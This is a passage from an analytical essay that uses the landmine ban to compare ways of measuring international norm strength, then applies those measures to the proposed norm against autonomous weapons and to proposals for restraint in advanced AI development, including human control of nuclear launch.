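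Some of the disagreement in the table comes from timing. Stockpile destruction reflects decisions governments made ten or twenty years ago, so a country that destroyed its mines in 2003 still counts today even if its current government regrets it. Justifications and reactions can change within weeks. When a norm starts to weaken, the slow indicators will therefore still show strong support for years after the fast ones begin to show decline.

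The indicators also describe different groups of states, so they can disagree and still be accurate. Membership and implementation mostly describe states at peace, while the conduct of threatened members describes a handful of countries that would gain something from breaking the rule. The norm may be thoroughly internalized in Portugal, which has no reason to mine its border, but not in Poland.

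### Three schemes for combining the evidence

Scholars have proposed several ways to combine such evidence into one assessment. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* notes that scholars draw on a norm's legal character and institutionalization, compliance and implementation, and concordance, often in combination. The three schemes below measure a norm's strength (or robustness) rather than its stage, so they cannot directly show whether it is cascading. They do show how much an assessment depends on the choice of indicators.

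Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon use two indicators, concordance and international institutionalization, in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*. International institutionalization is how far international law and organizations have incorporated the idea. They tested both indicators on two norms about how countries should deal with past atrocities. They found that legal accountability, the expectation that perpetrators face trial, became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong. Truth-seeking, the expectation that countries investigate and publicize what happened, emerged later and remains weak. This separation is valuable because many people treat the two norms as one.

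The mine ban is strong under this scheme. More than four-fifths of the world's states belong to the treaty, which has regular meetings, deadlines and support staff. An older UN agreement, amended in 1996, also restricts how armies may use mines, and it binds the United States, China and Russia. The withdrawals lower concordance slightly and leave the institutions intact. Russia's extensive use of mines does not affect the score, because the scheme does not measure conduct.

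Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed a broader scheme in *Norms under Challenge* (2019). They call a norm robust when the actors it addresses widely accept its claims and it generally guides their actions. They measure acceptance by concordance and third-party reactions to violations, and guidance by compliance and implementation.

The mine ban does less well here. Concordance is still high, and so is implementation, because members have destroyed stockpiles. Reactions are moderate, since states objected to Ukraine's suspension but did little else. Compliance is high among members as a whole but much lower among those at war. The norm seems robust overall but weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

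The scheme does not fit the withdrawals well. Leaving a treaty under its own rules is not a violation, so other states' criticism of Finland is not strictly a reaction to a violation. Once Finland has left, its mines also stop counting as non-compliance. If researchers measure compliance only among current members, the rate could improve because the most likely violators have left. Researchers can avoid this by tracking a fixed group of states, such as all those that were members in 2024.

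Simmons and Jo consider a norm more robust when its supporters include states with different cultures and interests, international organizations, non-state actors, and institutions from the local to the global level. Such support makes the norm harder to dismiss as one group's special interest. It also makes enforcement more credible, because some supporters will have the means to act.

Their most original argument, borrowed from finance, is that a norm is safer when no single shock would make all its supporters want to abandon it. An investor who owns many unrelated assets is likewise safer than one whose assets all fall together.

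Suppose a treaty has 160 members, and each has a 5 percent chance of facing a threat that would make it leave within ten years. On average, eight members will leave, whether the threats are independent or shared. If they are independent, the number will almost never exceed 20. If a single threat affects every member, there is a 95 percent chance that nobody leaves and a 5 percent chance that everyone does, and the treaty collapses.

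The mine ban fits this argument well. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a shared shock for the members on Russia's border, and most of them decided to leave the treaty. Members in Africa and Latin America faced no such shock and stayed. The norm also has support beyond governments. Since 2000, more than fifty armed groups have signed a pledge against antipersonnel mines organized by Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organization. The main gap in this diversity is among large military powers. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely.

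A diverse membership helps a norm survive, but it is weaker evidence of the norm's strength in any one place. A treaty may keep 162 members because few of them face temptation at the same time. The portfolio argument would then correctly predict that the ban will last, but it would be of little use in predicting whether the next member to face an invasion will respect it.

| Scheme | What it counts | Verdict on the mine ban |
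|---|---|---|
| Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon | Concordance and international institutionalization | Strong, with a small recent decline |
| Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | Concordance, third-party reactions, compliance and implementation | Fairly robust, but weaker since 2022 |
| Simmons and Jo | Diversity of supporters | Robust, with a gap among major military powers and states near Russia |

The three assessments differ less in their overall direction than in which new events would change them. If several more governments laid mines while continuing to praise the treaty, the assessment based on Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's scheme would change immediately, but the one based on Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's would not. If ten small countries in different regions joined the treaty, all three assessments would improve a little, even if no army had changed its conduct.

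The best scheme depends on the purpose. To test whether the norm *causes* states to avoid mines, a researcher needs a measure that excludes conduct, which favors Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's scheme. The measure should include conduct if the goal is to find out how much protection the norm gives civilians. Simmons and Jo's scheme is the most useful for asking whether a norm would survive a future shock.

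### Strong law with weak practice, and the reverse

Two mismatches are common. In the more familiar one, a norm is strong in law but weak in practice, as with the torture ban and the right to food.

A strong norm can also coexist with weak law. This mismatch is less obvious, and a treaty count would miss it. Simmons and Jo cite the political scientist Sarah Percy, who argued in *Mercenaries: Strong Norm, Weak Law* (2007) that the norm against mercenaries is strong but the law against them is very poor.

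The law against mercenaries is weak. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines a mercenary by six conditions, and a fighter must meet all of them. One is that the fighter is motivated by private gain and has been promised pay by a party to the conflict far above what its own soldiers of similar rank receive. A hired fighter can therefore escape the definition by claiming to believe in the cause. The UN adopted a separate convention against mercenaries in 1989, but it took twelve years to enter into force and has fewer than forty members, none of them permanent members of the Security Council.

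Percy argues that the law on mercenaries turned out badly because the negotiators cared about the issue. The usual explanation is that governments wanted loopholes, either because they did not much care or because they hoped to hire mercenaries themselves. The negotiators thought mercenaries shameful because they killed for money, so they wrote that motive into the definition, even though a court can hardly ever prove it. They also wanted to leave out foreigners whom most people respect, such as the Nepalese Gurkhas in the British army, and every exclusion created another gap. African governments, whose countries had suffered most from mercenaries after independence, were among those pushing hardest for a ban, and they had little reason to want one that didn't work.

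Speech and conduct support her view that the norm was strong. Private military companies insist that they are not mercenaries. In the 1990s Kofi Annan considered hiring a private firm to separate fighters from refugees in the Rwandan refugee camps, but concluded that the world might not be ready for it. Russia denied for years any connection to the Wagner Group, a private army that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged only in 2023 that the state had funded the group.

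Other evidence suggests that the norm against mercenaries may be weaker. Angola and Sierra Leone both hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company, to fight rebels in the 1990s. Countries may also avoid mercenaries for practical reasons. Janice Thomson argued in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) that states gave up private violence largely because it dragged them into conflicts they had not chosen. Russia also had practical reasons to hide Wagner's role, since secrecy let it fight without admitting it.

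Percy's case is still a problem for any scheme that relies heavily on institutions. Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's second indicator would lower the mercenary norm's score because its treaty has a bad definition and few members. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's indicators would partly correct for this by including reactions and conduct. The bias is reversed for the mine ban, whose excellent treaty raises its score.

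Analysts should check why the law on a practice is weak before lowering their confidence in the norm. If governments blocked a treaty because they wanted to keep the practice, the norm is probably weak. If they agreed about the practice but disagreed about a definition or a related issue, as they did with cloning, the missing treaty is little evidence that the norm is weak.

### Whether stages are the right scale

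The life-cycle model treats a norm as a fixed thing that moves along a line. Critics have attacked both halves of that picture.

Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True argue in *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms* (2012) that a norm's content keeps changing as the norm spreads. They studied two norms that the UN promotes: a balance of women and men in political decision-making, and gender mainstreaming, the practice of considering how every government policy affects women and men. In their account, such norms spread partly because they are vague enough for governments with different aims to adopt. Disputes among supporters and the influence of neighboring norms then keep changing what the norms require.

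If a norm's meaning changes as it spreads, a count of adopters can mislead in a way that better data will not fix. The first twenty governments to adopt gender mainstreaming, for example, may have accepted something different from the last twenty. An adoption curve would then count several norms as one.

The objection is weaker for a precise prohibition. The landmine treaty defines a mine by how it explodes, so the ban covers a mine whether it came from a factory, a rebel's workshop or a drone. A device that a soldier sets off by remote control falls outside the definition. Members still disagree about some marginal questions, such as joint operations with states that use mines, but governments that joined in 1999 and 2026 accepted nearly the same rule. Stages are therefore more useful for precise prohibitions than for broad goals such as gender equality.

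García Iommi's criticism concerns the last stage, internalization, which she keeps but describes as the far end of the cascade, where people still argue about how to apply the norm. Under Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, a serious debate about mines in the parliaments of Finland and Poland shows that those countries had not internalized the mine ban. García Iommi's definition is easier to satisfy because it allows debate about application, and only the countries' decision that the ban should no longer bind them counts against internalization. It therefore dates the change to 2025 instead of implying that they had never internalized the norm.

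It is hard to say which reading is right for these five countries. They complied for 13 to about 22 years, but joined when Russia seemed less dangerous than it does now. They may have accepted the norm sincerely and then changed their minds, or they may always have thought they could do without mines only for the time being. Knowing what their officers and officials said in private before 2022 would help settle the question.

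The line also has no natural place for norms that move backward. The five departing states remain bound by the 1996 UN agreement, which restricts the use of mines without banning them. In effect, they have exchanged a prohibition for an older norm of regulation. They have not gone back to 1990, when hardly anyone questioned the weapon, so the word "regression" is misleading if it suggests that a norm returns through the stages in reverse. Their case fits García Iommi's suggestion that norms may regress because others replace them. Percy and Wayne Sandholtz likewise argue in *Why Norms Rarely Die* (2022) that it is unusual for a norm to die completely.

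The exits do not yet look like a cascade in reverse, in which each departure would make the next one easier and countries without a Russian border would begin to leave. None of those countries had done so by early December 2026. The clustering of the five exits is weak evidence of contagion, because four of the governments announced their intentions together and all five faced the same threat. A withdrawal by a member in Asia or Latin America that cited the European example would be much stronger evidence.

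Describing norms only by their strength, without assigning stages, would leave out why states conform. A stage is a claim about whether persuasion, social pressure or habit keeps the norm going, and each mechanism implies a different future. A norm that depends on social pressure should weaken when admired states abandon it and suffer no penalty, while one that depends on habit should hardly change. Strength scores alone give no basis for such predictions, so it is worth keeping stages as hypotheses about why states conform and using strength to describe how firmly they do.

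### One verdict or a profile

Combining the indicators into a single score is convenient, and sometimes unavoidable, as when a researcher compares fifty norms on seven indicators each. But the score depends on choices that the reader can no longer see.

Suppose an analyst rates the mine ban from 0 to 1 on each indicator and takes simple averages, which none of the three schemes requires. The narrow scheme gives 0.95, the average of 0.9 for concordance and 1.0 for institutionalization. The broader scheme keeps concordance but replaces institutionalization with reactions (0.5), compliance (0.6) and implementation (0.8), which gives 0.7. The scores differ only because the schemes use different indicators. If compliance then fell from 0.6 to 0.2, which would be a disaster for civilians, the broader score would fall only to 0.6 and the narrow score would not change.

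Averaging scores across states is especially risky for restraint norms, because a few violators can defeat the norm's purpose. If 190 states give up a weapon and three powerful ones keep using it, the average is still high. For such norms, the lowest score among the states that matter is often more informative than the mean.

A combined score can also hide changes that offset each other. The mine ban may be weakening on one of Stimmer's two measures of strength, the reach of expectations, and strengthening on the other, their clarity. The withdrawals have reduced the number of states that accept the rule, while the objections to Ukraine's suspension may have clarified that the rule applies in wartime.

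The best argument against profiles is that they let analysts avoid committing to a conclusion. With seven indicators, a norm's supporters can find one that is rising and its opponents can find one that is falling. Campaigners cited Lebanon's accession in 2026 and skeptics cited Poland's exit, and both were accurate. A profile is useful only if the analyst chooses the indicators before looking at the results and says which one matters most for the question.

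Among states that do not expect an invasion, the norm against landmines has nearly completed its cascade, and many of these states have probably internalized it. Among treaty members bordering Russia, the norm has lost most of its support since 2025, and they have turned to regulating mines instead of banning them. The major military powers outside the treaty have not accepted the norm. It has encouraged them to show restraint, but that restraint is weaker than it was in 2020. The best single label is "late cascade", but for a defense planner who wants to know whether a threatened country will lay mines, what threatened countries have done is a better guide than the label.

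## The proposed norm against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A few kinds are decades old, such as ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a crew could not react in time. Campaigners worry mainly about newer weapons that use software to find and attack people or vehicles over a wide area.

### What the norm would require

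Proposals differ in how much they would forbid. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, first demanded a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users cannot predict. It would let armies keep the rest, with limits on where, when and against what they use them. The most modest proposal would ban no type of weapon but would require armies to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

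A duty of human control is easy to support partly because it is vague. If an officer has twenty seconds to approve each target that a computer suggests, some people would call that control and others a formality. Until states agree on a standard, they cannot reliably identify violators, so the duty lacks the specific action that Jurkovich's definition of a norm requires.

A government can also accept the idea of human control while opposing a treaty, for instance because it thinks the existing laws of war are enough. Resistance to a treaty is therefore weaker evidence against the norm than it first appears.

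### The review conference of November 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The convention, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they restrict. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 members can block a proposal. They last adopted a protocol in 2003.

In September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. A month later Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with a draft due by 2028.

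The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Before the conference, it had demanded limits on when observers, especially the European Union, could speak. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority then backed the 2028 proposal, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But by Friday night, supporters were giving up phrases to win over Russia and the United States. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by 3:30.

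States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide later whether it should be binding.

Because of the consensus rule, this outcome mostly reflects what the least willing members would accept, so it is poor evidence of how far the norm has spread. It is better evidence about Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia spent a night getting a verb removed from the text, which suggests it thought a treaty could harm its interests.

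| State or group | Position on new rules | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary guidelines | Non-binding standards are better than immediate prohibitions |
| Russia | Refuses negotiations | The laws of war already cover these weapons, and states' defense interests also count |
| Israel | Opposes a binding treaty | Existing law is enough, and autonomy can make attacks more precise |
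| China | Open to banning a narrowly defined class | Only some autonomous weapons are unacceptable |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Want a binding protocol within a year | Existing law was not written for machines that choose targets |

According to Jurist, a legal news service, the central dispute is whether existing law is adequate. None of the three main opponents argues that machines should be allowed to kill without anyone being responsible.

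China's position is the hardest to interpret. In a 2022 working paper, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, act without human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so China could support a ban on such weapons and give up almost nothing. The legal definition of a mercenary has the same weakness, since a person must meet every criterion to qualify.

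### Four years of General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. States vote first in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The campaign coalition published the committee's totals for the first three years in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the 2026 total.

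| Year | Yes, no, abstain | Yes share | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 93% | Stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges these weapons raise |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 91% | Set up talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 92% | Asked CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | 92% | Called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

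The number of yes votes is misleading because it depends on attendance. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, the count rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the full Assembly in 2024 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes. The share of yes votes corrects for attendance and has hardly changed.

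Flat support for the resolutions is still modest progress, because they have become more demanding. In 2023 a government could vote yes only to express concern, but a government voting yes in 2026 was asking for negotiations to begin. However, the 2026 resolution left open whether the instrument would be binding, so a state that wants only voluntary guidelines could also vote for it.

Some of the states that matter most have changed their votes. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and no in 2025 and 2026, under President Trump. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 but voted no in 2026, together with the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. India moved the other way, voting no in 2023 and abstaining in 2024. A position that reverses when a new president takes office was probably never internalized, at least outside the administration that held it.

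Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the fifteen states that abstained in the full Assembly that year. They included Ukraine, Romania, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and the last four have since left the landmine treaty. The abstaining states may have objected to the new talks in New York rather than to limits on the weapons. A simpler explanation, which also fits the overlap with the landmine withdrawals, is that governments afraid of a Russian invasion do not want to rule out weapons that might help them resist it. Only nine states abstained in 2026, so at least six of the fifteen had changed their vote or stayed away.

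### Whether the norm has tipped

Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping criterion requires support from about a third of all states and from critical states. The proposed norm against autonomous weapons meets only one of these conditions.

During the review conference, the campaign coalition announced that 98 States, or 51 percent of the UN's 193 members, support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. A government that is open to negotiating may still reject the result.

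Other counts are higher or lower depending on what they treat as support:

- 163 states (84 percent) voted in October 2026 for negotiations on an instrument of some kind.
- More than 70 (at least 36 percent) accepted the CCW expert group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).
- About a dozen (6 percent) backed a one-year deadline for a binding protocol.

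All but the last exceed a third. The count of states willing to negotiate from the draft elements is the most useful for judging momentum, because it grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. There is no treaty to sign, so the fairest comparison is with the support that governments had declared for a landmine ban by May 1997, before it had a text.

The positions of the critical states suggest the opposite. A ban on autonomous weapons cannot achieve its purpose without the countries that build and use them, which include the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. After the conference, Agence France-Presse reported that countries with the technology are reluctant to accept a binding agreement (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). None of the seven states that led the push for a treaty is a leading developer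 of the weapons.

The landmine norm cascaded without the United States, but Britain and France, which produced mines, gave them up. No leading developer has offered to give up autonomous weapons. France and Germany have favored banning weapons that operate wholly outside human control, but they have also said they do not want such weapons.

A norm against autonomous weapons would probably need more critical states to join than the norm against mines did. A mine's usefulness to an army depends little on whether the enemy also has mines. But an army that waits for human approval may lose to one whose weapons react in a fraction of a second, so each government's restraint depends more heavily on its rivals' restraint. The tipping point, if there is one, could therefore be well above a third.

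### National policies

The best-known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

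The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. American officials have said that the appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that an operator need not approve each target. A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgment even if the weapon then selects the targets. The department can also change the directive on its own authority. Congress requires notice of any changes but has not made the policy law.

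Even so, the directive is some evidence for the norm. The department adopted it before any treaty talks had started, and it requires officials to justify an autonomous weapon in a way they do not have to justify an ordinary missile. The directive fits a norm of human responsibility much better than a norm against the weapons themselves.

Few countries seem to have banned autonomous weapons in domestic law. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution in 2018, not a statute, saying that Belgian forces should never use them. Britain has a policy against weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", but that phrase is about as flexible as the American one.

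Reportedly, 98 governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but hardly any have legally restricted their own armies. The reverse is true of heritable genome editing, which many countries prohibit even though there is no worldwide treaty. Countries without autonomous weapons may see no need for a domestic law. Others may be unwilling to bind themselves before their rivals do, which would make their support for a treaty conditional.

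### Use in war and the problem of verification

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars. Such reports often cover systems with very different degrees of autonomy. On many Ukrainian and Russian drones, an operator chooses the target and software steers the last few hundred meters after jamming has cut the radio link. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a program called Lavender that suggested people as targets, but officers approved the strikes. Neither system is autonomous if autonomy means selecting targets without any human involvement.

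The most famous alleged case of full autonomy is still uncertain. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a drone had chosen a victim by itself, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to confirm each attack.

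Investigators can identify an antipersonnel mine from its fragments, but a weapon's autonomy depends on its software. An update that leaves no visible trace might allow a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval to attack without it. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a processor powerful enough to recognize targets, and a hit in a heavily jammed area suggests that nobody was steering at the end. Neither shows whether a person or the software selected the target. The logs of what the operator saw and ordered would settle the question, but the army that carried out the strike controls them.

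Nobody outside those armies can therefore calculate a compliance rate. Third-party reactions are also a weaker indicator here, because governments can hardly condemn a violation that no one can prove. The Libyan report produced many headlines but little reaction from governments. This could mean that they did not regard autonomous attacks as wrong, or only that they did not know whether one had happened. In either case, the condemnation that should accompany a norm cascade is missing.

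### What the users of these weapons say

An army that insists a person remained in control is claiming that the norm does not cover its act. On the scale of violators' responses, that claim usually suggests the norm has reached the cascade stage or a later one.

Such claims are common. The Israeli military said that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Kargu-2's manufacturer gave a similar defense. American officials point to Directive 3000.09.

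These statements deserve less weight than Syria's denials about chemical weapons. International inspectors could contradict Syria, but outsiders can rarely check who approved a drone strike, so a false claim carries little risk. The statements may also be evidence only of an older norm. The laws of war require someone to judge whether an attack is lawful, so an army accused of leaving that judgment to a computer would have to respond even if nobody had proposed a rule on autonomous weapons.

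Some officials do not make the concession. In early 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". Russia argued in a 2024 working paper that talks on these weapons must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Neither statement is quite a defense of killing without human control, but both are closer to rejecting a limit than the Israeli and American statements are.

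### A blocked cascade or an early campaign

Supporters of a treaty can argue that the norm has already passed its tipping point and that the CCW's procedure hides this. Most states want binding rules, and a few have used the consensus rule to block them. The same thing happened with landmines in 1996, when CCW members agreed only on restrictions, so Canada and its allies negotiated a ban outside the convention and opened it for signature the following year. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway to prepare a similar "parallel process", according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

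Supporters also cite public opinion. In an October 2026 poll from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty to control AI weapons, 94 percent of British respondents favored one. But the question was general, like those that made the public look almost unanimous about nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how many respondents would object to using an autonomous drone if it were the best way to save British soldiers.

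Skeptics think the norm is at the emergence stage and may be in retreat. The United States used to support the yearly resolution and now opposes it. Armies are using more autonomy each year, and none has faced noticeable consequences. A treaty negotiated without the main military powers might gain a hundred members but, like the nuclear weapons ban, include none of the states that own the weapons. Skeptics can add that supporters have not agreed on what to prohibit, so the number of supporters is less meaningful.

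The skeptics' reading fits the evidence better, although it probably understates the change since 2023. Late emergence best describes a binding rule against autonomous attacks on people, because more than a third of states have declared support but no critical state has given up a weapon it wants. The vaguer principle that a human should remain responsible for the use of force has spread much further. Even Israel and the United States, which voted against negotiations, invoke it to defend their own conduct. The principle has outlasted several changes of government, perhaps because an army can endorse it without changing any of its weapons.

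## Restraint in developing advanced AI and what would show movement

Rules on autonomous weapons would limit what armies do with AI. Other proposals would limit what developers build, or prevent machines from making one especially dangerous decision. These proposals would restrict different actors in different ways, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others, even though press reports often group them together.

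| Proposed norm | Who must act | What they must do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until shown safe | Developers, with governments to enforce the ban | Not build AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks | Someone to judge when it is safe |
| Agreed red lines | Governments | Agree on limits that AI must never cross | The limits themselves |
| Pause at a danger threshold | Companies that train the most capable models | Stop training when safeguards fall behind | Thresholds that outsiders can check |
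| Human control over nuclear launch | Nuclear-armed states | Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people | Support from all nine, and a way to verify it |

### The superintelligence statement and the red-lines call

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. At least 71,390 people have signed, by the institute's own count.

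The signatures show that the proposed norm has many advocates, which is typical of emergence. They do not show adoption, because the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign and no government of a country with a leading developer has endorsed the ban. Many of those companies say openly that they intend to build superintelligence. On the scale of violators' responses, openly pursuing the forbidden act suggests that a norm has barely begun to emerge.

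The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organizers' own poll found 64 percent of respondents agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Polls on nuclear weapons produced similar majorities, which shrank once researchers described a case in which restraint would lead to soldiers' deaths. A comparable test here would be to ask people whether they still want the ban if it delays a cure for cancer or if a rival country ignores it.

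Searching speeches for the word "superintelligence" is now a less reliable way to track this norm. In September 2026 the White House said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mentions of the word will probably rise sharply, but most will refer to ordinary AI.

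A second campaign asks governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced the campaign on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

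Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement. That is only weak evidence against the norm, since campaigners often choose early dates to create urgency. The list of supporters is more informative. A signature from one serving foreign minister of a country with a leading developer would be stronger evidence for the norm than signatures from ten former heads of state, who can sign freely because they no longer have to defend a policy or answer to an industry.

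The Global Call for AI Red Lines also does not yet propose a norm in Jurkovich's sense. It gives governments a duty to negotiate, but nobody can identify a violator until governments choose the lines. The agreement it proposes would build partly on companies' voluntary commitments, one of the best known of which disappeared in February 2026.

### What the United States and China have said

Human control over nuclear launch has the most official support of the four proposals. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Britain, France and the United States had jointly made a similar commitment in 2022.

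Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the two leaders had not acted out of concern that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). The promise therefore required neither government to change anything. But China had resisted making such a declaration until then, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. That resistance suggests China expected the declaration to have some consequences.

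A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might be tempted to build a system that can launch nuclear weapons without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, called Perimeter, although by most accounts a small crew still had to give the final order. A clear commitment from Russia not to automate launch would therefore be better evidence that the norm is advancing than the same commitment from a state that has never wanted such a system.

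Russia had a good opportunity to support a statement on AI on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their declaration does not mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). One of them may have objected to a sentence on AI, or nobody may have proposed one, so the omission is not good evidence that support has fallen.

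The United States and China have also discussed AI more broadly. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both steps. Neither step obliges a government to refrain from anything, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963.

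An incident channel could still produce useful evidence later. If an AI system causes harm across a border and the responsible government uses the channel to explain itself, analysts can ask what it thought it had to excuse.

After the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions" and then as a rule that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

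The version covering any military decision would prohibit a drone from choosing even one target on its own, while the version covering only the launch of major operations would let a general start a war and leave every later strike to machines.

It is unclear from China's written account which one the leaders meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the call for AI to remain "under human control" only to Xi and does not mention military decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe any specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders. EconoTimes also reports that on the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Meanwhile, American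 diplomats were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons at the review conference in Geneva.

Bessent's claim is much weaker evidence than the Lima statement because it is one official's oral account of a private conversation, and he runs the Treasury, not the armed forces. The rule he described would be far more ambitious, though. His claim does suggest that the administration thought the public would welcome such an agreement, since he presented it as one of the trip's main achievements.

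The nuclear norm is probably in late emergence among the nuclear-armed states. Four of the nine have stated it, including two rivals, but none has had to give anything up for it. The broader norm on military decisions is at an earlier stage.

### Why companies are critical actors

In the life-cycle model, the critical actors are states, but a few companies are more critical than most governments to limiting AI development. Managers at perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, decide whether to train a more capable model. More than 180 states have no leading developer, and all of them could endorse a pause without delaying any model.

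The United States and China are still critical states because they can order companies to stop development, control their access to chips, and reward or punish restraint. But both governments have mostly left the decision about restraint to the companies so far, and an analyst who studies only governments will miss most of the relevant conduct.

Restraint is also fragile when it depends on every critical actor. Suppose each of five leading companies has a 90 percent chance of respecting a pause, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With ten companies, it falls to about 35 percent. Real companies watch each other, so one company's restraint could encourage others to hold back, or the first defection could end the pause. Either way, whether the least willing company has promised to pause matters more than the share of companies that have.

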